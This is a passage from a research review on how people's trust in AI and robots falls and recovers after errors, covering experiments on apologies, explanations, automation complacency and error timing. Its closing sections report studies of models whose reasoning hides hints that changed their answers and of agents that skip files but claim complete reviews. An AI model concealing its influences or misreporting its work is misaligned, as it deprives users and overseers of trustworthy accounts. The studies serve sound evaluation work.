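The claim was also fictional. The researchers had scripted the same improvement for every group and added a six-second pause to make the update seem real. They did not test what happens when an AI announces an update and then keeps making errors. People would probably notice the errors on familiar items. One participant regained trust after the apology, then lost it again when the AI misidentified a cow. On unfamiliar items, a false update announcement could do harm for much longer.

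### Judging unfamiliar answers by familiar ones

Participants judged the AI's answers correctly for 99.7% of familiar shapes but only 49.8% of unfamiliar ones. When they didn't know the answer, they tended to go by how the AI had done on the familiar item just before. The odds that they would accept its next answer were 1.62 times as high for shapes, and 1.56 times as high for animals, if it had been right rather than wrong. For shapes, someone who accepted half of the AI's answers after a mistake would accept about 62% after a correct one.

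This shortcut is useful only if the AI is about as accurate on unfamiliar items as on familiar ones. An AI trained mostly on pictures of pets might recognise every cat but misidentify most markhors, so users who saw it succeed with cats would trust it too much. A specialist wildlife system might lose its users' trust by confusing breeds of dog, even though it is excellent at identifying rare birds. Pareek and colleagues recommend letting people work with an AI on familiar tasks where it is about as accurate as it is elsewhere.

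The shortcut doesn't seem to have helped much even in this experiment. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over familiar and unfamiliar items, a participant who accepted every answer about an unfamiliar item would have been right 60% of the time. Participants were right only about 49% or 50% of the time. One familiar item is a poor guide to an AI's accuracy, since an AI that is right 80% of the time still gets one in five items wrong. A running count over several items would have been more informative.

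### A study assistant that fails on the fourth day

Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, came closer to testing a system that works well, fails once and then works again. On each of seven working days, 171 participants studied a text and took a five-question quiz on it. An assistant called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to study. The researchers had prepared the recommendations, but participants believed that language-processing algorithms produced them.

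PLANT gave two of the four groups accurate recommendations on all seven days. It gave the other two a faulty recommendation on the fourth day and accurate ones on the other six. From the beginning, one group of each kind could read a short description of how PLANT worked. After the failure, the affected group with this description also learned that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem had been solved. Its members could click a button to read a plausible reason for the failure and see which passages PLANT should have recommended.

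Participants rated their trust after each quiz on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | People | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate, with explanation | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Always accurate, no explanation | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Failure on day 4, with explanation | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Failure on day 4, no explanation | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The description of how PLANT worked had no significant effect on trust on the first day, or at any time in the groups whose assistant never failed. The failure lowered trust in PLANT by about 10 points. After one accurate recommendation, trust had risen by 11.4 points in the group with explanations but by only 3.9 in the group without them.

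Zafari and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the idea that explanations help restore trust, because the 5.1-point difference between the two groups on day 5 was not statistically significant. But they had predicted that trust would increase more in the group with explanations, and it did, by a statistically significant 7.5 points or so (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 14). Part of this extra increase came from that group's lower trust on day 4, but by day 5 its trust was also 0.9 points above its day 3 level, while the other group's was 5.0 points below. This is weak evidence that the explanations sped up recovery.

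The explanation may not have caused the recovery, however. Participants read in the same message that the problem had been solved, and Pareek and colleagues raised trust with a notice of improvement that gave no reason for the errors. A third group told only about the fix would have helped separate the two effects. The group without explanations may also have caught up later, as a similar group did in Han and Ko's experiment. Two more accurate days followed, but Zafari and colleagues tested recovery only between days 4 and 5.

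Participants had also seen little evidence that PLANT was reliable. Three successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Trust was already about 85 on the first day, so it must have rested mostly on what participants expected of the assistant. The failure also did them little harm, because they could always read the full text and each quiz carried a bonus of at most 2.50 euros. A worker whose assistant makes an expensive mistake after being right 300 times has more reason to keep trusting it, but also a bigger loss to worry about.

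The ratings don't show whether participants changed how they used PLANT. Some said in interviews that they had checked its recommendations against the original texts, but the researchers did not design the study to test whether explanations affected this checking. Long studies are also hard to run. Only 13 of 75 people finished a seven-week pilot, so the researchers cut the main study to seven days.

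### A reason that takes time to work

The explanation in *When Robots Say No* also seemed to help only later. The 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined to help them for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of their sight. Half of the participants read only "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate.

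Trust fell sharply in both groups. On a scale from 1 to 10, it went from 8.11 to 4.26 when the robot didn't give its reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 when it did. By the end of the game, trust had climbed back to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it, a significant difference.

A longer questionnaire, which participants filled in before and after the game, provides almost no evidence that giving the reason helped. Trust fell by 6.35 points out of 100 without the reason and by 5.79 with it, a difference of just 0.56 points. The researchers still treat this as further support for explanations because only the drop without the reason was statistically significant.

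If the benefit is real, people may need to see good performance before they believe an explanation. A player who reads that the robot is helping someone else can expect it to return, and its return then supports the explanation, whereas one who reads "I'm busy" doesn't know whether to expect another refusal. The same could be true of PLANT, whose users had reason to expect an accurate recommendation on day 5 if the fault had been fixed.

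However, the robot had refused for a good reason and had not made an error. Once players knew the reason, they had little cause to trust it less, which may not be true after an error. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the experiment could not show whether those who distrusted it would have chosen to work alone.

### Early and late errors

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the timing of a single error affects trust. The 364 participants played either military operators or social media moderators and reviewed 14 images that an AI had classified, learning the correct answer after each one. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Every mistake was a false alarm, and a separate group had rated the candidate mistakes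 as severe or not.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

| Position of the error | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Minor errors made almost no difference to trust at any point, while severe errors lowered it, especially at the end. One participant commented: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The effect was clearest in the military scenario, and none of the comparisons in the social media scenario was significant.

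The evidence that a late severe error is worse than an early one is weaker. The 0.26-point gap between them is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce with some 45 people in each group. The two groups in the bottom row saw no errors and so should have had the same experience, yet their ratings differed by 0.14 points. The significant pairwise comparisons were between late severe errors in the military scenario and either minor errors or none, not between late and early severe errors.

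Freel and colleagues attribute the pattern to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. They also note that a late error leaves no time for trust to recover. Participants who saw the AI fail on the first image then saw it get 13 right, while those who saw it fail on the last image rated it immediately. To separate recency from recovery time, the researchers could have followed the error in every group with another 13 images that the AI got right, and then asked for a rating.

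Giving more weight to a recent error isn't always a bias, because it is a better sign that a system has just broken than an early error followed by many successes.

Earlier robot studies had different results on when failures damage trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one by Luebbers and colleagues in which failures at the end of a task did the most damage, and one by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning. An early error gives people a bad first impression but leaves time for trust to recover, so the results may depend on when researchers ask people about their trust.

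Companies could also use timing to raise trust without improving their products. Freel and colleagues warn that a system could put its weaker answers early in a session and its best ones at the end. They recommend keeping a chronological record of outputs and errors, so that users and auditors can judge the whole session.

### When the failures repeat

Esterwood and Robert expected all repair messages, including promises to do better, to become less convincing with each new failure. They tested this with 100 people who worked with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot brought ten boxes, and participants checked each serial number. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong.

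The robot gave each group the same kind of message after all three errors, except for one group, which got no message. Its promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box." Its explanation was "I see, that was the wrong serial number." This restates the error without giving a cause, so the experiment is a poor test of failure explanations.

The results did not show the messages becoming steadily less effective. Averaged over all participants, the type of message did not significantly affect the loss of trust after the first, second or third error. The differences between messages did vary significantly from one error to the next, but not as Esterwood and Robert had predicted. The clearest effect came after the second error, when promises limited the loss of trust more among people with a positive attitude to working with robots than among people with a less positive one.

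People who liked the idea of working with robots may have been too ready to believe a promise that the robot had already broken once. They could also have reasoned that the robot had kept it for two boxes. But this effect appeared after only one of the three errors, in groups of 20 people, and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three errors separately. Esterwood and Robert also counted any increase in trust as zero, so their analysis could detect a smaller loss of trust but not a gain.

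Later errors reduced trust about as much as the first. Compared with people whose robot made no mistakes, people whose robot erred and stayed silent lost 1.08 more points of trust after the first error, 0.93 after the second and 1.00 after the third. A careful user would have reacted less each time. Under the contract formula, the first error raises the estimated risk of another by 15 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by 6, because the user already knows from earlier errors that the robot is often wrong. Participants may have kept reacting strongly because they hoped after each pair of correct boxes that the problem was over.

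*When Robots Say No* also summarises a later experiment by Esterwood and Robert on repeated failures. None of the messages fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity, and trust did not return to its level before the failures. The robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover, so this experiment can't show whether the messages had become less effective with repetition or had never worked well.

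In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in the other. It succeeded at each task and later failed. After each failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

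Trust in the delivery robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. The tasks differed and the researchers randomised their order, so the smaller recovery doesn't show that a second apology works less well than the first.

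Participants rated their trust after the apology and before the robot did anything else, so better performance can't explain the recovery. But every participant received the apology, and some of the recovery might have happened without it as the disappointment wore off.

The apology mainly changed how participants felt about the robot's manner. After the failed delivery, ratings of its warmth and communication rose to the high 70s, above where they had started. Ratings of its competence and consistency, which had been in the 70s before the failure, rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is fairly sensible, since the robot had been polite about its mistake but had not yet shown that it could deliver the next brick. An overall trust score combines both kinds of rating, so a robot that repeatedly fails and apologises well could score higher than its performance justifies.

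## Experiments on spotting rare errors in a reliable system

The office worker stopped checking after 300 correct results and so missed the error in contract 301. Psychologists call this automation complacency. People who supervise a system that usually works watch it less closely, and miss its failures or notice them too late. Automation bias, a related problem with decision aids, causes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

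### Watching an automated system

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions elsewhere, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

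After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than people with varying reliability. One of the constant levels was low, which suggests that changes in a system's performance help keep people alert, not just frequent failures. The average level of reliability seems to matter too, since May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though they still did worse than people who monitored without automation.

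Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. They could recognise a failure when they looked for one, so they missed failures because they had other tasks. Most people who use an AI assistant at work also have other tasks.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions, a problem Molloy and Parasuraman had studied in 1996. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, most of all when the displays were hard to read. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Bailey's 2004 dissertation,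 *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, seems to describe the same two experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

Some of this decline may be sensible. A person with two tasks should spend less time watching the one that rarely goes wrong, and the cost-of-checking example showed that a careful user of a very reliable assistant might check nothing. So missing a rare failure does not by itself prove complacency. It is a mistake if the failure is serious enough to justify more attention, as it would be in a real cockpit.

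Bailey and Scerbo also found that monitoring got worse with experience. People using a reliable system see almost entirely correct results, so they get little practice at recognising errors. In 100 cases with an AI that errs 40% of the time, a person can learn from about 40 errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, nine people in ten would encounter no errors in 100 cases.

### Why good instincts fail when errors are rare

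Rare errors are a problem even for an attentive user. Suppose the worker glances at each contract and suspects 90% of the wrong dates but only 5% of the right ones. Even with instincts this good, the chance that a suspected date is wrong depends on how often the assistant errs.

| Error rate | Errors in 10,000 contracts | Suspicions about wrong dates | Suspicions about right dates | Share of suspicions that are justified |
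|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

With the most reliable assistant, the worker would investigate about 56 suspicions for every error found. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only when the risk of an error is above 2%, so the worker would do slightly better to ignore these suspicions. At an error rate of 0.1%, a warning sign is worth acting on only if it appears about 20 times as often with wrong results as with right ones. The suspicions the worker forms at a glance arise only 18 times as often with wrong results.

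An explanation might help people catch an AI's rare errors if, after reading it, they reject wrong answers much more often than right ones, but it can't if they reject both about equally often.

### Explanations that persuade

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. After giving a first answer, they saw an AI's prediction and could change it. The AI was right for 11 of 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

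When the AI disagreed with them, people with no AI experience who read the text explanations switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with some AI experience were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, switching 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but they rejected about half of its useful corrections.

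Spillner and colleagues present these figures as exploratory and did not test the differences between the subgroups. They tested the text and bar chart versions in a second round, with a different AI from the first, so any difference between these versions and no explanation could be partly due to the change of AI.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. 87% of participants missed it, though the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. The participants who hurried were no less accurate than the others, so they were probably not just clicking through.

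In that test the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is a sensible way to save time, but errors that match what the user already thinks get the least attention. The error on Contract 301 was of this kind, because anyone who skimmed the main text would also have found 31 December.

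### More confidence without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 master's students worked out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

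| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate without raising their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy, which was 33.7% both before and after the explanation on puzzles that the AI got wrong. There was no sign of a benefit from the explanation, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

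A second experiment split 100 students into separate groups, and the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in the groups that had the AI's help. It did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw an explanation, a heat map or probabilities. A student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%.

### Explanations that people can follow

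Cohen and colleagues got the opposite result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
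| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than that of students who saw only its answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones, so the explanations helped mainly by reducing underreliance.

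Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but they note that the experiments also used different AI models and explanations. Another possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A student can check each step of the explanation against the text and find the one that doesn't follow, just as the worker could check a sentence about clause 4 against the clause itself. The test had only four wrong answers, so the result may depend on how obvious the flaws in those four explanations were. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

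Even this success would not carry over directly to a very reliable system. Suppose the office worker judged 10,000 contracts as well as these students judged LSAT questions, and the assistant made 10 errors. The worker would correct about 5 of them and reject about 1,080 correct results. The students rejected wrong answers between four and nine times as often as right ones, well short of the 20 times needed at that error rate. But their AI was wrong 40% of the time. People who know that an AI is almost always right would probably reject its answers less readily, and no experiment has shown whether they would still notice the wrong ones.

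### Three errors at a baggage scanner

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave people a longer run of correct results before an AI failed. Their 280 participants screened X-ray images of baggage for weapons and tools with the AI's help. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. The three errors were misses for half the participants and false alarms, in which the AI reported a forbidden object in a harmless bag, for the other half.

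The explanation was either a heat map of the area that led to the detection or two pictures of similar objects from the AI's training data. Some people saw it with every bag, some only with difficult bags and some only if they asked. Two comparison groups saw no explanation. Participants could also open a bag to find out for certain what was in it, but this meant a 10-second wait.

People noticed the errors, agreeing with the AI far less often on the three wrong results than before or afterwards. But the researchers had chosen easy bags so that novices could see the mistakes for themselves, and three errors in a row are easier to notice than one because the first puts people on guard. The researchers excluded one further participant for agreeing with all three wrong results, although that is an extreme case of the overreliance they were studying.

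While the AI was failing, people were less likely to agree with a wrong result when they saw the heat map than when they saw the similar pictures. The odds were 0.3 times as high, so if 20% of people agreed after seeing the similar pictures, about 7% would agree after seeing the heat map. A heat map can show that the AI based its result on a harmless object, whereas two pictures of real knives may make the object look more like a knife.

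Among people who saw an explanation with every bag, neither the heat map nor the similar pictures significantly changed accuracy or how often people opened bags, compared with no explanation, so the experiment does not show that the heat map was better than nothing. The similar pictures made people agree with the AI more often overall, which was usually the right choice because the AI was usually correct.

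People opened more bags during false alarms than during misses, and those who could ask for explanations did so much more often during false alarms. People have more reason to check when there is an alarm than when there isn't, which fits the distinction between errors of commission and omission. But after a false alarm, people could see a heat map or similar pictures, while after a miss they could only read that the AI had found nothing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of the explanation.

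People who got explanations only on request opened more bags during the errors than people who always got them. By the end they also rated the AI as more trustworthy, so higher trust and closer checking can evidently go together. But Wang and colleagues excluded eight people who had not asked for explanations both before and after the errors, so the remaining group may have been unusually curious.

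Opening a bag also cost participants more than it might seem. They earned 15 cents for each correct decision and had 30 minutes for an unknown number of bags. If a bag took 40 seconds and a participant expected to run out of time, a 10-second wait to open it would cost about a quarter of the next bonus. Opening the bag would then be worthwhile only if the participant's own answer had more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

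### What makes a check worthwhile

At an error rate of 0.1%, a 2-euro check saves only 10 cents on average, so the worker accepts everything, including the next contract like 301. Three kinds of information could change that. A record of similar cases can show that the risk is much higher than average, as it was for contracts with amendments. A signal that conditions have changed can show that the old record no longer applies. The assistant can also provide something that is cheaper to check. At 5 cents a check, it would be worth checking every contract.

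### Something cheap to check

This has the most experimental support of the three. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click.

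The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, they used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. All but three people opened at least one document. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues placed the documents in the same window, which probably helped, but they also told participants to evaluate the AI, gave them up to five minutes for each claim and made half of its verdicts wrong. Someone whose AI is right 999 times in 1,000 would have much less reason to click. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they improved people's decisions.

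Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Checking less saves time if the explanation summarizes the documents accurately, but a user who reads only the explanation will not find out when it is inaccurate.

A quiz tournament provides further evidence that people use explanations they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with AI agents that were right between 30% and 80% of the time. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question.

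One team had the same answer as an AI that was 95% confident, but switched to the correct answer of another AI that was only 80% confident because a player trusted its citation more. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. Citing the right clue may be easier for an AI with the correct answer, and such citations were more common with correct answers in their data. Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, which are weaker signs of a correct answer than coherent reasoning.

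The evidence must also be able to reveal that the answer is wrong. If the assistant cited clause 4 for contract 301, the worker could open it in a second, read "31 December" and still miss the error. To expose the error, the assistant would have to show every passage that affects the end date, or at least list the pages it had not used.

### A record for cases like this one

The quiz tournament also showed how people use a record they build up themselves. On other questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking the team. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ.

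An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more often on subjects where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them play on literature and military history. By the researchers' estimate, eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew all the answers in advance. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, and usually muted too late.

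This is evidence that people can match their reliance to the kind of case, but nobody gave a record to some teams and withheld it from others. The AIs also gave wrong answers 29.4% of the time when answering alone, so a team could learn the AIs' weak subjects within a few games. Users of a system that errs once in 1,000 cases would see too few errors to learn its weaknesses this way, so a developer or tester would have to give them the record as a capability explanation. None of these experiments tested whether such a record helps people catch rare errors.

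### A signal that conditions have changed

Evidence for the third kind of information is mostly indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better when its reliability changed, but the researchers changed the automation itself, which is different from warning people about a change. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) provided more direct evidence when they found that people were more likely to be complacent with a reliable system if they had no explanation for its behaviour.

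An obvious way to signal possible errors is to show the AI's confidence, and this did help people avoid the faulty scout robot's errors. The newer studies are less encouraging. When trivia teams revised an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. In the LSAT experiment, the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than students who saw only the answer.

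People follow confidence figures even when the figures are uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. In a reliable system, a badly calibrated figure could therefore do harm by reassuring users about the few results they most need to check.

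A signal could instead describe the case itself, such as a notice that a contract is poorly scanned or uses an unfamiliar template. The assistant would not have to detect its own errors, but the notice would have to be rare to be useful. Suppose the assistant errs on 0.1% of contracts and half of those errors occur in contracts with the notice. If 5% of contracts carry the notice, the risk of an error in each is 1%, which is too low to justify a check that costs 2 euros. If only 2% carry it, the risk is 2.5%, which is high enough to justify the check.

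## Tests of whether a model's account of its own failure is true

In most of the user experiments, researchers wrote both the error and its explanation, so they could make the explanation true. An assistant based on a language model writes its own explanation, so when it tells the office worker "I skipped the pages after the signatures", the worker has to consider whether it did.

### Why a model can be wrong about its own error

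A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to follow the text so far. It answers "Why did you get contract 501 wrong?" in the same way, from text that includes the contract, the wrong date and the worker's complaint about an amendment. "I overlooked the amendment" is a natural reply to that complaint, even if the real problem was a blurred scan. The calculations that produced the error don't appear in the conversation, so the model can't find the cause there.

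A true account is still possible. The model has the same contract available when it explains the error, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research in which models had access to some information about themselves that outsiders lacked. But ordinary text generation doesn't guarantee that the model will use such information.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an account written afterwards, this text can influence the answer, but it can still leave out other factors that affected the answer.

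Researchers can't observe a model's decision directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness.

### The hint test

One way around this is to plant a cause, so that the experimenter knows what a faithful account should mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

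1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks C.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model now picks B, the experimenter counts the hint as the cause.
4. The experimenter checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint or defends B on other grounds.

The disclosure rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning acknowledges that hint.

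Testing whether models disclose what changed their answers goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for using the hints, disclosure stayed below 2%.

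Young used 498 questions, and text hints changed 10,276 answers. Models disclosed the hint at an average rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, with no clear relation to model size. The rate also varied with the hint and with how disclosure was judged. In the strict method, an AI model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method counted certain key phrases as disclosure and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models.

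| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

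The results depend heavily on the definition. In the row for expert opinion, models almost always acknowledged the professor by the second method, but by the strict one they presented the professor's view as a reason for their answer only about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a looser standard of disclosure and perhaps a newer version of the model. So a user can't treat a score of 70% as the chance that a given explanation is true.

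Some of the apparent omissions may also be cases where the answer changed by chance, not because of the hint. Young tried a sixth hint that only moved the wrong option to first place, and answers changed to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If answers change that often whatever the hint, there was nothing to disclose in up to 186 of the 650 cases in the table's first row, and the strict disclosure rate for that hint could be nearer 50%.

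Even so, models least often acknowledged using a hint when it was their own earlier answer or an expert's opinion, the hints most like ordinary conversation. A worker who writes "I think it ends on 31 December, please confirm" gives the model a hint of this kind.

People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but their answers may just have been brief, since the prompt asked them to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons.

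A more basic objection, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might reconsider because of the professor's hint, find an argument for B and report that argument accurately. Its account would be incomplete rather than false. But the missing part can be the important one for repairing trust, because a user who doesn't know that the hint prompted the change can't predict that a similar hint will prompt another.

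### Asking the model afterwards

The hint test mostly examines reasoning that comes before an answer, while a failure explanation comes after it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a test closer to that situation. The experimenters inserted sentences into a model's written reasoning, which reliably changed its answers, and then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. Models disclosed plausible insertions only some of the time and extreme ones hardly ever. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions relatively often, but extreme ones in only 17.9% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

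In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models explain mistakes they had actually made. Each model read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets, so a model that judged age by style would mismatch them. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked for an explanation.

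| Model | Accuracy before the reveal | Stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The accuracy and confidence figures come from sessions without added context, while the explanations also cover two other versions of the task.

DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most and was the least accurate of the six. Lee concludes that explanations of this kind are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. That doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek may well have been stereotyping, and a model can describe a fault correctly and still have it. The comparison with GPT-4o does show that a self-critical tone is a poor guide to accuracy, since the two models were wrong about equally often but explained themselves very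 differently.

Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing whether the diagnosis was useful. In some sessions, Lee told the models in advance that writers may adapt their style to their audience. This reminder should have helped DeepSeek if its only problem was taking formal writing as a sign of age, but DeepSeek scored 18%, no better than before. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 63% to 84%. The experiment used only three texts by three people, which is too small a sample to show how common these results are.

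Explanations can also be judged by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next, which is what the office worker needs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this with other AI models as the predictors and finds that models' explanations of themselves do help. It also finds "highly misleading" explanations, which led every predictor to the wrong prediction. On this evidence, the worker can treat an assistant's account as a reasonable first guess about where the next error will be.

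### Reports of work that the model did not do

Some accounts describe what the model did, not what inside it caused the failure. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a file reader, usually finishes with a report of what it did. *MCAIR* (2026) counts the report as unfaithful if it indicates success when the record of the agent's actions shows that the agent did not complete the task. Faithfulness about actions is much easier to test than faithfulness about reasons, because software can record every file the agent opens.

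In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five jobs reviewing sets of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the models' limits, and the agents were told to report how they had scoped their review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

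Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents skipped at least one file 67.9% of the time. In those incomplete runs, 52.8% of agents claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The share that gave a misleading report, by either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted faults in the files.

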